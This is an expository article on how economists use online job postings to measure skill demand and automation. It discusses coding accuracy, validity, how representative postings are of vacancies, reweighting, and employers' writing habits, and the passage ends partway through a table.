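# Measuring Automation and Skill Demand from Job Postings: How Valid Is Text-Based Skill Coding?

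## How job postings became data on skills and automation

Job postings data are large collections of job advertisements whose text researchers have turned into structured records. Since about 2010, when large online collections became available, economists have used them to track which skills employers want, how jobs change, and whether machines are taking over parts of people's work. A job posting is the published advertisement for a vacancy, which is a position an employer is trying to fill, whether or not anyone advertises it. Economists usually want to study vacancies and jobs, but their data consist of advertisements.

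### Automation as a change in tasks

Much of this research rests on what economists call the task approach, the idea that machines take over particular tasks and rarely replace a whole job at once. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers substitute for people in routine tasks, meaning work that follows explicit rules. Monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line is routine in this sense, and so is much of what bookkeepers and cashiers used to do. Driving through city traffic was not routine in 2003, because nobody could write down the rules for it.

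In the model, output is Q = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β, where R is routine labour, C is computing power, N is nonroutine labour and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much nonroutine work matters. R and C are added together, so a firm can swap one for the other, and the wage for routine work falls with the price of computing. As computing gets cheaper, firms use more routine input, and all of the increase comes from computers. The extra routine input makes nonroutine work more productive, so its relative wage rises and some workers move into it.

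If that is roughly right, automation should change what employers ask people to do, even where the job title stays the same. But whether employers automate a task also depends on the cost of labour. Autor (2013), in *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, gives the example of Nissan, which used robots heavily in Japan and far more sparingly in India, where labour was cheap. A task can therefore stay in job advertisements for years after a machine could have done it.

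A task is a unit of work that produces output, such as preparing invoices. A skill is a capability a worker uses to perform tasks, such as bookkeeping. As Autor points out, the distinction matters because the tasks done by people with a given skill can change. Suppose software starts preparing a firm's invoices. The firm may still need someone with bookkeeping skill to catch the software's mistakes. A researcher who tracks only the word "bookkeeping" would miss the automation, while one who tracks only invoice preparation might conclude that the firm no longer values the skill. Researchers do not always separate the two terms. For example, *Job Skill Requirements* (Handel, 2020) uses "skill" for the technical task requirements of a job.

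### Fixed scores for occupations

Before postings data, American researchers mostly took their task measures from government databases of occupations. The Labor Department first issued the Dictionary of Occupational Titles in 1939. The department's analysts visited workplaces and scored more than 12,000 detailed occupations on 44 scales. The Dictionary's successor, O*NET, covers about 900 occupations and draws largely on surveys of workers, who rate, for example, how important an activity is to their job on a scale from 1 to 5. O*NET also contains more than 19,500 written task statements. One edition lists thirty tasks for *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, from reconciling bank records to operating "10-key calculators, typewriters, and copy machines".

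Researchers usually gave each worker in a census or labour force survey the scores of their occupation, then tracked changes in employment. Measured routine work fell if the number of bookkeepers halved, but it did not change if every bookkeeper stopped typing in entries and began forecasting cash flow, because the occupation's score stayed the same.

Autor, Levy and Murnane partly got round this problem by comparing the 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary for the same occupations. They estimated that changes within occupations accounted for almost half of the shift towards college-educated labour that their model could explain. But the 1991 edition was only a partial revision, and Autor later wrote that the Dictionary's updates seemed to be biased towards the status quo, which would mean the true change was larger than measured. Handel concluded in 2020 that measured skill change in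 the United States reflected the growth and decline of occupations, and that change within them was largely unknown. Germany repeatedly surveyed workers about what they did, and most of the change in tasks there between 1979 and 1999 took place within detailed occupations.

*The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) built comparable data from scanned pages of the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. Programs found and separated the job advertisements, identified their titles and counted words associated with each type of task. In about 7.8 million advertisements, words for routine cognitive tasks fell from 2.0 to 0.9 per thousand between 1950 and 2000, while words for nonroutine analytic tasks rose from 2.9 to 5.5. About 88 percent of the overall change in task content occurred within job titles. Three big-city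 papers are a narrow base, and changes in wording could reflect changes in how employers write rather than in the work itself. The length of advertisements showed no trend, which rules out one form of that problem but not others.

### What the datasets hold

For recent years, most academic studies use postings from Lightcast, formerly Burning Glass Technologies. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, its programs have collected postings from over 220,000 job boards and company websites. Indeed and LinkedIn also share some data from their own platforms with researchers. The National Labor Exchange (NLx), a non-profit partnership between an employers' association and the state workforce agencies, receives postings from more than 300,000 employers and has shared them with researchers through a research hub since 2021.

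A raw job posting record contains little more than a title, an employer, a place, a date and a block of text. Lightcast codes these records to derive up to 70 items per posting, including occupation, required education, salary and skills. Skill coding labels the skills an employer asks for, usually by matching the text to a skill taxonomy, which is a fixed list of skills. Lightcast has its own taxonomy, and the main public one is ESCO, which the European Commission describes as a dictionary of occupations and skills. ESCO contains 13,939 skills and 3,039 occupations in 28 languages, and its first purpose was to help match jobseekers to jobs across Europe.

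Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) built an open toolkit that assigns O\*NET task codes and ESCO skill codes to postings. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* includes the toolkit's output for a real barista advertisement. The program correctly found the tasks of preparing and serving hot or cold beverages and restocking shelves. It also returned "Determine packaging requirements" and assigning duties to project personnel, neither of which a reader would easily find in the text. It listed the employer as the parent company that had bought the coffee chain. A user of the finished dataset would see the codes without the advertisement and would have no reason to doubt them.

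### From a job to a regression

The path from a job to a published estimate has seven stages: the job, the vacancy, the posting, the collected dataset, the skill code, the aggregate and the regression. Here is an invented posting to follow through these stages.

> Bookkeeper wanted, Dayton and Springfield. Family plumbing supplier seeks organised person to process invoices, reconcile bank statements and run payroll. QuickBooks essential, degree preferred. We excel at customer service!

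A job posting can misdescribe the job before anyone collects it. For example, a supplier advertising for a bookkeeper may already have software that matches invoices to orders, and the last bookkeeper may have spent most afternoons phoning customers who had not paid. If the owner reused an advertisement from ten years ago, the tasks it lists are wrong. The number of vacancies is also uncertain, because one posting may cover two positions in different towns, or the owner may have promised the job to a nephew and be advertising only for form's sake. A rival supplier may fill an identical vacancy by word of mouth, which leaves no trace in the data.

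The owner named three of O*NET's thirty tasks in the posting and left out spreadsheets because any bookkeeper can use them. The degree is only preferred, so the person hired may not have one.

Lightcast collects published advertisements and removes duplicates by comparing fields such as title, company and location within a 60-day window. If an employer advertises a job on its own website and a staffing agency reposts it under the agency's name, the agency's copy may remain as a second posting. Any copy posted after the 60 days counts as new. When an advertisement names several cities, Lightcast records only the first, so a job listed under Dayton and then Springfield is recorded only in Dayton.

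A program that searches for "excel" and ignores capital letters will label this posting with Microsoft Excel because of the sentence about customer service. The job does involve Microsoft Excel, but the posting doesn't mention it. Codes can also change after a posting is first coded, because Lightcast recodes its entire history every four weeks with its latest software. This applies new skill labels to old postings, but it also means that two researchers who download data for the same year in different months can get different counts.

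To calculate an aggregate such as the share of bookkeeper postings that mention Excel each year, a researcher must first decide which postings are for bookkeepers. Many job titles are harder to classify than this one. Workshift, a publication about education and work, reports that four public tools for coding job titles picked the right detailed occupation only 30 to 49 percent of the time. The share can also change because the mix of advertisers changes, for example when small firms start to post online, even if the jobs themselves stay the same.

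The last step is a regression, which might relate the skills in a firm's postings to its spending on software. Firms that buy more software may also employ recruiters who write longer advertisements and name more skills. If so, the estimate would reflect differences in how advertisements are written as well as differences in the work. Even purely random coding errors can distort the estimate.

### Counting the errors

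Researchers check skill codes by having people, or lately language models, read a sample and decide what each posting really asks for. Take 1,000 bookkeeper postings, with invented counts for Excel:

| | Really asks for Excel | Does not ask for Excel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled "Excel" | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not labelled | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of 1,000 postings, 100 ask for Excel, and the coding labels 120 as asking for it, 80 of them correctly. Precision, the share of labelled postings that really ask for the skill, is 80 of 120, or 67 percent. Recall, the share of postings asking for the skill that get the label, is 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false-positive rate, the share of postings not asking for the skill that get the label anyway, is 40 of 900, or 4.4 percent. The measured share of postings that ask for Excel is 12 percent, against a true 10 percent,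 because the 20 misses offset only part of the 40 false labels.

When a skill is rare, false positives can far outnumber missed postings, so the two errors no longer cancel out in the measured share of postings that ask for the skill. Suppose 10 of 1,000 postings ask for a skill, and a program has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of about 4.4 percent. It finds 8 of the 10 postings and wrongly labels 44 others. Its precision is 15 percent, and the measured share is more than five times the true one. Even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, a precision figure from one skill or year does not carry over to another where the skill is rarer.

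Published tables do not always use these terms in the same way. Meisenbacher and colleagues took 10,000 sentences that their program had marked as describing a skill and 10,000 that it had not, and had three language models judge them. Using Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, they report a "true positive rate" of 0.717 and a "false positive rate" of 0.283. These add up to one because both are shares of the marked sentences, so the first is actually precision. From the same table, recall within the sample is about 79 percent and the false-positive rate, as defined above, is about 26 percent. All these figures assume that Gemini's judgments were correct.

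### Kinds of validity

A program can score well on precision and recall and still measure the job poorly, because those scores only reflect how accurately it codes the posting's text. Validity is the extent to which a measure captures what a researcher means by it.

Content validity is about whether a measure covers the concept. Autor describes a problem with a survey question that he and Handel used to measure routine work, which asked how much of the day people spent on short, repetitive tasks. Cleaners and security guards reported about as much as clerks did, and transport workers reported substantially more. Autor and Handel had meant work that a computer could be programmed to do, but respondents thought they meant monotonous work. Counting the word "repetitive" in job postings could lead to the same mistake.

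Convergent validity is agreement with an independent measure of the same thing. Atalay and colleagues showed that their newspaper measures correlate with the scores in the Dictionary and O*NET. But parts of O*NET are not independent of job postings. According to its *What's New?* page, O*NET drew the lists of sought-after software in its May 2026 update from employer postings, and the percentages for bookkeeping clerks in its *Hot Technologies* table come from Lightcast's 2023 data. If Lightcast and O*NET agree about bookkeepers' software, that is partly because O*NET uses Lightcast's data. The ratings that O*NET collects from workers do not have this problem, though they have other problems as a benchmark.

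Predictive validity is the extent to which a measure forecasts what it should. Autor, Levy and Murnane reasoned that industries with more routine work in 1960 should have adopted computers faster. On average, an industry whose routine share was ten percentage points higher in 1960 stood about 19 points higher in the 1997 ranking of industries by computer use. Routine share explained only a tenth of the variation between industries, however, so the test supports the measure without showing that it is precise. A measure can also predict well for the wrong reason. For example, the number of skills in a firm's postings might predict its wages only because large firms pay more and write longer advertisements.

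## Which jobs are advertised online and how postings are counted

Statisticians measure vacancies by drawing employers at random from a register and asking how many positions each one is trying to fill. Job postings are not sampled at random. A posting enters a dataset only if an employer advertised it online, on a site that the data company's programs visit and can read, and the programs did not discard it as a duplicate. Even millions of postings can therefore misrepresent the labour market, and collecting more won't help if the same kinds of jobs stay missing.

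### Vacancies without postings and postings without vacancies

Employers fill many positions without advertising them online. Napierala, Kvetan and Branka (2022), in *Assessing the representativeness of online job advertisements*, a working paper for the EU's vocational training agency Cedefop, give several reasons. A leading technology firm may receive enough unsolicited applications, a bar can put a notice in its window, and a small firm may find online advertising too expensive. Employers may be more inclined to advertise online when a job is hard to fill, which would skew postings towards occupations with shortages. National rules also affect which jobs appear online, because many countries require employers to report vacancies to public employment services, which increasingly publish them there.

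A monthly count of vacancies can miss a great deal of hiring. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) asks US workplaces each month how many vacancies they have on the last day and how many people they hired. Steven Davis and colleagues, whose work Workshift cites, found that workplaces with no vacancies at the end of one month made more than 40 percent of all hires in the next. Some of those hires must have filled jobs that opened and closed between two month-ends, and employers may have advertised those jobs, so the figure does not mean that 40 percent of hiring happens without advertising.

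Online postings can also overstate vacancies, because some firms post advertisements to collect CVs or leave them online after they have stopped hiring. There is little evidence on how often this happens. *Review of Burning Glass Job-ad Data* (Lancaster, Mahoney-Nair and Ratcliff, 2019) cites only anecdotes, which suggest that employers use a small share of advertisements for IT jobs to gather information about potential applicants. Other postings offer apprenticeships or training places, which statisticians do not count as vacancies. However, a single posting may cover many positions, so counting postings can also understate vacancies.

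### Duplicates and changes in the sites collected

The same advertisement often appears on several websites. Carnevale, Jayasundera and Repnikov (2014), in *Understanding Online Job Ads Data*, report that Burning Glass, now Lightcast, discarded as duplicates more than half of the advertisements its programs collected. Its published count therefore depends heavily on how it identifies duplicates. When Morgan and colleagues (2017) checked 40 postings for physician assistants by hand, they found three duplicates that the company had missed. Two were for a job that had stayed online for more than two months, longer than the company's 60-day window for detecting duplicates.

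Lancaster and colleagues compared two collections of job postings for Virginia in July 2017. The commercial Burning Glass file held 63,610 postings. A state file, which combined NLx postings with the state's own job bank and a feed of jobs for veterans, held 47,908. Meisenbacher and colleagues summarize the result as 29 percent duplicates in Burning Glass and 6 percent in NLx, a difference that would be a serious problem for the commercial data.

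The two percentages come from different tests, and neither is a reliable estimate of how many postings were copies. In the Burning Glass file, the researchers counted two postings as duplicates if they had the same date, employer, location and broad occupational group. If a hospital advertised for a surgical nurse and a children's nurse on the same day, the two postings would have counted as duplicates. When the researchers compared all 52 fields, they found no duplicates, but that test is too strict, since a copy with one altered field counts as a new job. For the state file, they compared the full text of the job description as well as the other fields. Half of the 3,032 matches were for truck drivers, and the researchers kept them all because a firm may have had several identical openings.

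The employer's name was missing from 21 percent of Burning Glass postings and from almost none in the state file. Lancaster and colleagues attribute this to staffing companies, which often do not disclose their clients. Researchers who link postings to firms therefore lose about a fifth of the data, mostly postings from staffing companies. Occupation was missing from 3 percent of Burning Glass postings and 17 percent of the state's. Earlier studies covered in the review estimated that Burning Glass codes were more than 80 percent accurate for fields such as city and broad occupation, and 80 percent accurate or less for detailed occupation, education and experience.

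Growth in postings may also reflect growth in the number of websites searched. Burning Glass visited between 15,000 and 32,000 websites in about 2013, depending on the source, and about 50,000 in 2019. Lightcast's current figure is over 220,000. Changes at a single website can also affect the counts. The classified advertising site Craigslist began charging employers $25 or more for job postings that had been free. Cajner and Ratner (2016) estimated that this cut the total number of advertisements in Help Wanted OnLine, a rival series, by 12 percent and the number of new ones by 22 percent. A researcher who did not know about the fee could easily have mistaken the drop for a fall in the demand for labour.

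### New postings and open vacancies

Economists distinguish a flow, which is a number of events over a period, from a stock, which is a number of things that exist at one moment. New postings in March are a flow. JOLTS measures a stock, the vacancies open on the last day of the month. If conditions are steady, the two are related by a simple formula:

open vacancies = new vacancies per month × average number of months to fill one

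Suppose hospitals in a town post 100 nursing jobs a month and take two months to fill each one, while restaurants post 100 kitchen jobs a month and fill each in a week. Nursing makes up half of new postings, but at any moment about 200 nursing jobs and 25 kitchen jobs are open, so nursing makes up 89 percent of vacancies. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who compares them will find a large "bias" even if employers advertise every job.

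To convert one into the other, researchers need to know how long vacancies last, and postings are a poor guide to that. Rothwell (2014) compared the median time that postings for each occupation stayed online with the share of vacancies that took 30 days or more to fill in an Oregon employer survey, and the correlation was only 0.47. Official counts also differ, since some European countries record vacancies on a single day of the quarter and others take a three-month average. Lightcast reports a correlation of 0.87 over ten years between its active postings, rather than its new ones, and the UK statistics office's vacancy survey. This is good evidence that the two rise and fall together, but it doesn't show whether Lightcast's count is too high or has the right mix of jobs.

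### How postings compare with surveys

The best-known early estimate comes from Carnevale and colleagues at Georgetown University, who compared Burning Glass postings from 2013 with JOLTS. In what they called a back-of-the-envelope calculation, they estimated that employers posted 60 to 70 percent of job openings online. The share was 80 to 90 percent for jobs requiring at least a bachelor's degree, 30 to 40 percent for those requiring some college or a two-year degree, and 40 to 60 percent for those requiring a high school diploma. About half of the postings gave no education requirement, so the researchers filled in the missing values statistically. Burning Glass later put the overall share at about 85 percent.

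These percentages are ratios of two counts, so they cannot establish the chance that an employer advertises a vacancy online. Carnevale and colleagues mention in a footnote that Help Wanted OnLine held 28 percent more advertisements than JOLTS had openings, but the share of vacancies advertised cannot exceed 100 percent. If duplicates and postings without jobs can push the ratio above 100 percent, they can also make a ratio of 65 percent overstate coverage.

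Most later studies have therefore compared shares rather than totals. Hershbein and Kahn (2018) found that computer and mathematical jobs made up about four times as large a share of Burning Glass postings as of US employment, while food service, construction, production and transport were underrepresented. A 2026 analysis by Marissa Hashizume, an economist writing for the NLx Research Hub, found a smaller gap for computing. Hashizume compared 11.5 million expired NLx postings with an estimated 183.8 million job changes in the 2025 Current Population Survey, the main US household survey of work. LMI on the Web's *Understanding How to Use Job Postings Better in Predicting Hiring Activity* reports that the two shares were within two percentage points of each other for most of the 22 major occupational groups. Computing accounted for 7 percent of postings and 4 percent of job changes, healthcare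 practitioners for 14 and 5 percent, and construction for 2 and 6 percent.

Two percentage points is a wide margin for a small group. An occupation with 3 percent of job changes and 1 percent of postings would fall within it, although the postings would understate the occupation's share by two thirds. The computing figure is also less reliable for a single state than for the country, because an employer may advertise one remote software job in dozens of states.

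European postings are skewed the same way. Napierala and colleagues compared postings from the last quarter of 2020 with the EU's labour force survey, using people who had recently started a job as a stand-in for vacancies. In every country except Estonia, high-skilled occupations were overrepresented in postings, and middle- and low-skilled ones were underrepresented. Capital cities and industrial regions were also overrepresented. The researchers treated a share as correct if it fell within the survey's 95 percent confidence interval. Smaller surveys have wider intervals, which makes this test easier to pass, so some shares may have passed mainly because the survey was imprecise.

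Two OECD papers compare Lightcast postings with national sources by region, sector and occupation. *How well do online job postings match national sources in European countries?* covers ten countries from 2019 to 2022. *How well do online job postings match national sources in large English speaking countries?* covers Australia, Canada, the UK and the US, where the match was considerably better for regions than for sectors or occupations. Lancaster and colleagues had found the same in Virginia, where their two files had a correlation of 0.996 across nine regions and 0.756 across 23 occupational groups. Location is easier to code than occupation, and large regions have more postings in any collection, which alone produces a high correlation.

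The Virginia files also disagree in ways one would not expect from the national studies. Both contain online postings from one state in one month, but management jobs made up 25 percent of the state file and 10 percent of the Burning Glass file, while computing jobs made up 13 and 21 percent. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, compared the site's postings from 2018 to 2022 with official statistics and found too many construction postings in all eight countries studied, while healthcare and finance tended to have too few. Studies of Burning Glass data had mostly found too few construction postings and too many in healthcare and finance. Part of the difference may come from how Indeed's researchers had to assign job titles to sectors, but it would be unwise to apply a correction from one provider's data to another's. The occupational mix of Indeed's postings had a correlation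 of 0.72 to 0.86 with that of new hires in five countries including the UK and Germany, but only 0.65 in Italy and 0.53 in Spain.

Surveys are also an unreliable standard, because some firms don't respond, new firms are missing from statisticians' registers, and large public employers may not know how many vacancies their departments have. Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica (2026), in *Analyzing Non-Random Selectivity in Online Job Advertisements*, compared EU postings from 2022 with two measures of hiring from the labour force survey. They found 1.4 postings for each recent job starter in the published figures, but 5 for each new hire they identified from the survey's individual records. Not all of the excess is error in the postings, because employers fail to fill some vacancies.

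Leythienne and Homa (2025) of Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, concluded in *Covering gaps in job vacancy statistics using OJAs* that analysts can use the shares of postings but not the absolute numbers. They found that occupations with many employees generally also had many postings, and that the ranking of occupations by postings per employee was stable from 2019 to 2023. They were considering dropping some occupations with implausible results, such as schoolteachers. Their conclusion seems too generous if it covers the shares at a single point in time, since Napierala and colleagues found systematic errors in those shares. A ranking can be correct even when a group's share is off by half. The stability over time is more reassuring for studies of change, because if postings overstate computing jobs by the same factor every year, the growth rate of their share will still be about right.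 Hershbein and Kahn likewise found only small changes in the bias of Burning Glass data between 2007 and 2015.

### Reweighting by occupation

If a dataset has too many office jobs and too few driving jobs, a researcher can give each office posting less weight and each driving posting more. Here is an invented example with 1,000 postings in three occupations and vacancy shares from an employer survey.

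| Occupation | Share of postings | Share of vacancies | Weight | Postings that ask for computer skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 60% | 30% | 0.5 | 50% |
| Sales staff | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| Drivers | 10% | 40% | 4 | 5% |

Each group's weight is its share of vacancies divided by its share of postings. Without weights, 365 of the 1,000 postings, or 36.5 percent, ask for computer skills. With weights, the share is 0.3 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 23 percent. The unweighted share is therefore too high by more than half.

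That calculation assumes that, within each occupation, the jobs employers advertise online resemble the ones they don't. Suppose employers advertise only half of office vacancies online, and the other half are in small firms where only 20 percent of the jobs require computer skills. The true share for office staff is then 35 percent and the true overall share is 18.5 percent, but reweighting by occupation still gives 23 percent. Collecting more online postings would not reveal the error, because the data would still exclude the jobs that employers don't advertise online.

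Weighting also magnifies chance variation. In the example, five of the 100 postings for drivers list computer skills. If two more happened to list them, the raw share would rise by 0.2 percentage points and the weighted share by 0.8. An occupation with no postings cannot be weighted.

Vacancy shares to use as a target are often hard to find. Eurostat publishes vacancies by country and industry but not by occupation or region. In the United States, JOLTS reports vacancies by industry but not by occupation, so American researchers usually use employment or hires by occupation instead. Employment is a questionable substitute because occupations with high turnover tend to have more vacancies per worker than those in which people stay for decades.

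Lovaglio and Mezzanzanica tried to relax the assumption that advertised and unadvertised jobs are alike. They divided the Italian labour market into 10,320 cells, one for each combination of 20 regions, 12 sectors and 43 occupations. Many cells had no postings. A model fitted only to cells with postings will tend to give biased estimates if some unmeasured factor makes employers in the empty cells less likely to advertise online.

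Their alternative, a sample selection model, estimates two equations together, one predicting whether a cell has any postings and the other predicting how many. If the errors of the two equations are correlated, some unmeasured factor affects both, and the model adjusts the predicted number of postings for it. In their results, this halved the excess of postings over the hiring benchmarks, while the standard reweighting method did not.

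To separate the two equations, the researchers needed something that affects whether employers advertise online but not how many postings they place. They used measures such as regional internet use. It is hard to see why internet use would affect only whether employers advertise, because those in a region where everyone looks for work online also have good reason to place more advertisements. The results suggest that unmeasured selection is a real problem, but I would not treat the corrected numbers as settled.

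### The Polish calibration study

Poland is one of the countries where an official survey counts vacancies by occupation. *Enhancing the Demand for Labour survey by including skills* (Beręsewicz, Białkowska and colleagues, 2019) combines this survey with online advertisements, which list skills that the survey does not cover. The survey goes to 100,000 employers, though more than a third did not respond in the years studied. A position counts as vacant if it was empty on the survey day and the employer had tried to fill it and was ready to hire a suitable candidate.

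The 38,100 advertisements came from the job search engine Careerjet.pl on one day in late March of 2011, 2013 and 2014. Two people read each one and marked by hand which of eleven broad kinds of skill it mentioned. The researchers left out advertisements from public employment offices, whose forms gave employers little room to describe the job. Only 7.6 percent of the employment office advertisements mentioned self-organisation, compared with 59.1 percent of those on Careerjet.

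The method, calibration, is a general form of the reweighting above. Each advertisement starts with the same weight, which is the number of vacancies in the survey divided by the number of advertisements. In 2014, that was roughly 52,700 divided by 12,900, or about four vacancies per advertisement. The method then looks for new weights that stay as close as possible to the starting ones while matching the survey:

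minimise Σ (wᵢ − dᵢ)² / dᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢxᵢ = T

Here dᵢ is the starting weight of advertisement i, wᵢ is its new weight, xᵢ records its occupation, and T is the survey's vacancy count for each of 34 occupations. If only occupation has to be matched, the solution is the ratio from the worked example.

Matching 34 totals at once gives some advertisements large weights and makes the estimates noisy. The researchers therefore also tried a version with a statistical model for each skill, which predicts how likely an advertisement is to mention the skill given its occupation. The weights then have to meet only two conditions. They must add up to the total number of vacancies, and the weighted predictions must add up to what the model predicts for the survey's mix of occupations. The preferred model was a LASSO, a regression that shrinks the coefficients of uninformative variables to zero. For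 interpersonal skills, this reduced the reported relative standard error from 17.6 to 6.3 percent. The researchers calculated the errors by repeating the whole procedure 500 times with resampled advertisements and with survey totals that varied within their margins of error.

| Skill | Share of advertisements, raw | Share after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Self-organisation | 58.6% | 43.9% |
| Interpersonal | 53.8% | 35.1% |
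| Computer | 33.0% | 22.3% |
| Managerial | 26.2% | 16.8% |
| Cognitive | 20.9% | 14.6% |
| Physical | 5.4% | 7.5% |
| Technical | 4.3% | 7.7% |

The raw advertisements overstated demand for most skills and understated demand for physical and technical ones (handling, assembling and repairing equipment). The main reason is that craft workers and machine operators, including drivers, accounted for about 38 percent of vacancies in the survey but only 9 percent of the advertisements. Business and administration associates, who work in mid-level office occupations, were overrepresented, with 4 percent of vacancies and 19 percent of advertisements. Using the raw figures to plan training would have put too much money into communication courses and too little into repair workshops.

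Calibration can only remove the part of the bias that occupation accounts for. The researchers measured how strongly each skill is associated with occupation on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.45 for computer skills and 0.42 for interpersonal skills, but only 0.17 for physical, 0.11 for office and 0.05 for mathematical skills. They judged that calibration was unlikely to work for the last three. The small change in the figure for office skills, from 3.9 to 3.2 percent, therefore does not show that the raw figure was nearly right.

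The researchers also had to assume that each advertisement represents one vacancy, and that advertised and unadvertised jobs in an occupation require the same skills. The Polish data cannot test the assumption about skills because the survey does not cover them. An employer survey that does could provide a check. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2016) used one from Minnesota to build measures of skill requirements similar to those they had built from Burning Glass postings, and found similar patterns in both. This supports using postings to study skill requirements, although the evidence comes from a single state, and similar patterns are weaker evidence than matching levels would be.

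## What employers write in a posting and what they leave out

Weighting can correct the mix of jobs in a dataset, but not how employers describe those jobs. Employers write postings to attract suitable applicants and deter the rest. As Workshift points out, HR departments do not write them to produce labour market data. They may leave out a skill that every applicant has, or list one that is useful but not required. Either choice distorts a measure of what the job requires, even if a program codes the text accurately.

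### Obvious skills and wished-for skills

An advertisement for an accountant rarely mentions arithmetic, and few employers still ask office staff to be able to use email. Employers have little reason to list a skill they can take for granted, so a skill can disappear from postings because everyone now has it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 percent of postings for clerks mentioned email in 2000 and 5 percent do today. A researcher who used these shares to measure demand would conclude that email had become less important in office work, when clerks had in fact come to depend on it. Employers do have to name less familiar requirements, such as a program a bookkeeper may not know, so postings tend to make jobs look more novel than they are.

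There is little direct evidence on how many skills employers leave out for this reason. Measuring this requires a source other than the posting, such as a survey of what workers do.

Employers also list skills they could do without, because adding one takes only another line. *The Longest Job Postings on Record*, an article from the recruitment consultancy Korn Ferry, describes an extreme case, a 62-line posting for a data-entry specialist with one to three years' experience. It included 17 responsibilities, 7 required qualifications, 3 preferred ones and a dozen core competencies. SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, quotes advice to call a requirement mandatory only if nobody could do the job without it, which suggests that employers do not reliably separate requirements from preferences.

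Employers may also use long lists to deter applicants. On one HR software platform, applications per posting rose from about 46 in 2021 to 95 in 2025, according to BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires* (2026). Korn Ferry reports that employers lengthen postings partly to filter out people who use AI to apply. When applicants are plentiful, as they also are in recessions, employers may ask for more skills even when the job has not changed.

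The skill lists are still informative. *Skill requirements in job advertisements* (2022) reports that jobs whose advertisements named more skills paid higher wages, even after allowing for occupation and firm. This relationship would not appear if employers added skills at random. Employers also have some reason to keep lists short, since Korn Ferry's consultants warn that long ones put off good candidates. But the wage evidence doesn't establish that workers use every skill listed, because employers who pay more can also be choosier.

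### Templates, legal wording and advertising language

Some of the text in a posting has little to do with the job. Workshift notes that HR departments have to follow organisational mandates and legal requirements, and that the law can differ substantially between US states. Many firms copy standard wording from a template into every posting. A sentence about dental insurance could lead a keyword program to record a dental skill for a warehouse job, and the mistake would recur in all of that firm's postings.

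An error in a template is repeated in every posting that uses it. Suppose a retailer adds "comfortable with digital tools" to its template in March and publishes 500 postings that month. The dataset gains 500 jobs that require digital skills because of one edit. A researcher who treats the postings as independent evidence will be far too confident that demand for digital skills has risen. Clustering standard errors by employer, which accounts for similarity among a firm's postings, would correct the overconfidence but not the false increase. Deleting sentences that recur across a firm's postings would remove the increase, but also real requirements that the firm's jobs share, such as handling cash.

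Standard forms can also lead employers to leave out skills, which is probably one reason the Polish employment offices' advertisements mentioned self-organisation much less often than those on Careerjet. The two sources probably also advertised different kinds of jobs.

Postings also contain advertising language. SHRM quotes advice to drop words such as "ninja", "rock star" and "top talent", because readers do not agree on what they mean. "Team player" is harder to interpret, since some employers mean it. A program that labels the phrase as teamwork has coded the text correctly, so the label counts as correct when precision is measured. But if a warehouse, a law firm and a bakery all ask for a team player out of habit, the label will not help a researcher find the jobs where teamwork matters most. Polish employers mentioned self-organisation and interpersonal skills most often, and these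 are also among the easiest skills to add out of habit.

### How much employers write about skills, education and pay

Workshift cites an analysis in which postings averaged roughly 1,000 words, but a typical one had fewer than 200 words arguably related to skills. Some had little or no information on skills. A program that searches the whole text therefore also searches about 800 words that aren't about skills, any of which could trigger a false label. Searching only the list of requirements avoids many of these errors if the program can find the list.

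A thousand words is long compared with postings in other datasets. *Skill-Driven Certification Pathways* (2025) used 2.5 million online advertisements from June 2023 to June 2024, with a median length of 327 words and the middle half between 142 and 522. Differences this large make skill counts from two datasets hard to compare, and a provider that adds a website with longer advertisements can raise its own count even if the jobs haven't changed.

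Only about 40 percent of postings state an education level, according to Georgetown research cited by Workshift. Some employers leave it out because they have no requirement, and others because the requirement is obvious, as it is for a doctor. In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 postings, 400 state an education level, and 200 of those require a degree. If the other 600 jobs have no education requirement, 20 percent of all the jobs require a degree. If those 600 require degrees at the same rate as the 400, the figure is 50 percent, and if they all require one, it is 80 percent.

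Claims that employers are abandoning degrees depend partly on how researchers count postings that don't mention education. Siocon, writing for Ongig, which sells job-description software, cites Indeed's finding that more than half of US postings in 2024 no longer required formal education. If that figure includes postings that don't mention education, it overstates how many employers would accept an applicant without qualifications.

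Pay is missing even more often. Workshift reports that few postings contain useful salary information, and a 2023 paper by Batra, Michaud and Mongey, cited by Meisenbacher and colleagues, is titled *Online job posts contain very little wage information*. Researchers who use postings to estimate what employers pay for a skill must therefore rely on the minority of postings that list pay or take wages from another source. If a state required employers to publish pay, more postings would list it, and the average listed wage might change even if no employer changed what it paid.

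### Longer postings and higher skill counts

Postings have become longer in recent years. Korn Ferry reports that the average posting on Indeed had 14.3 percent more words in 2025 than in 2021. On Greenhouse, a hiring platform, the average job description had 7.4 percent more characters in 2026 than in 2022. ERE, a trade publication for recruiters, reported in an article with hiring data from early 2023 that advertisements were 29 percent wordier than before the pandemic. These figures differ in website, period and unit. None follows the same jobs over time, so the averages would also rise if firms that write short advertisements placed fewer of them.

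Greenhouse also found that the number of sections in a posting grew by nearly 14 percent, and the number of sections about skills by almost 16 percent, so a program looking for skills would have had more to find in 2026. But the number of sections grew faster than the number of characters, so the average section must have become about 6 percent shorter, and some of the growth probably comes from changes in layout.

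Whether longer postings distort a skill measure depends on what employers add and on how the researcher counts. Consider an invented type of job whose postings average 400 words and 10 skill codes, and suppose the average length rises by 15 percent, to 460 words:

| What employers add | Words | Codes per posting | Codes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original posting) | 400 | 10 | 25.0 |
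| More of the same kinds of text, for an unchanged job | 460 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
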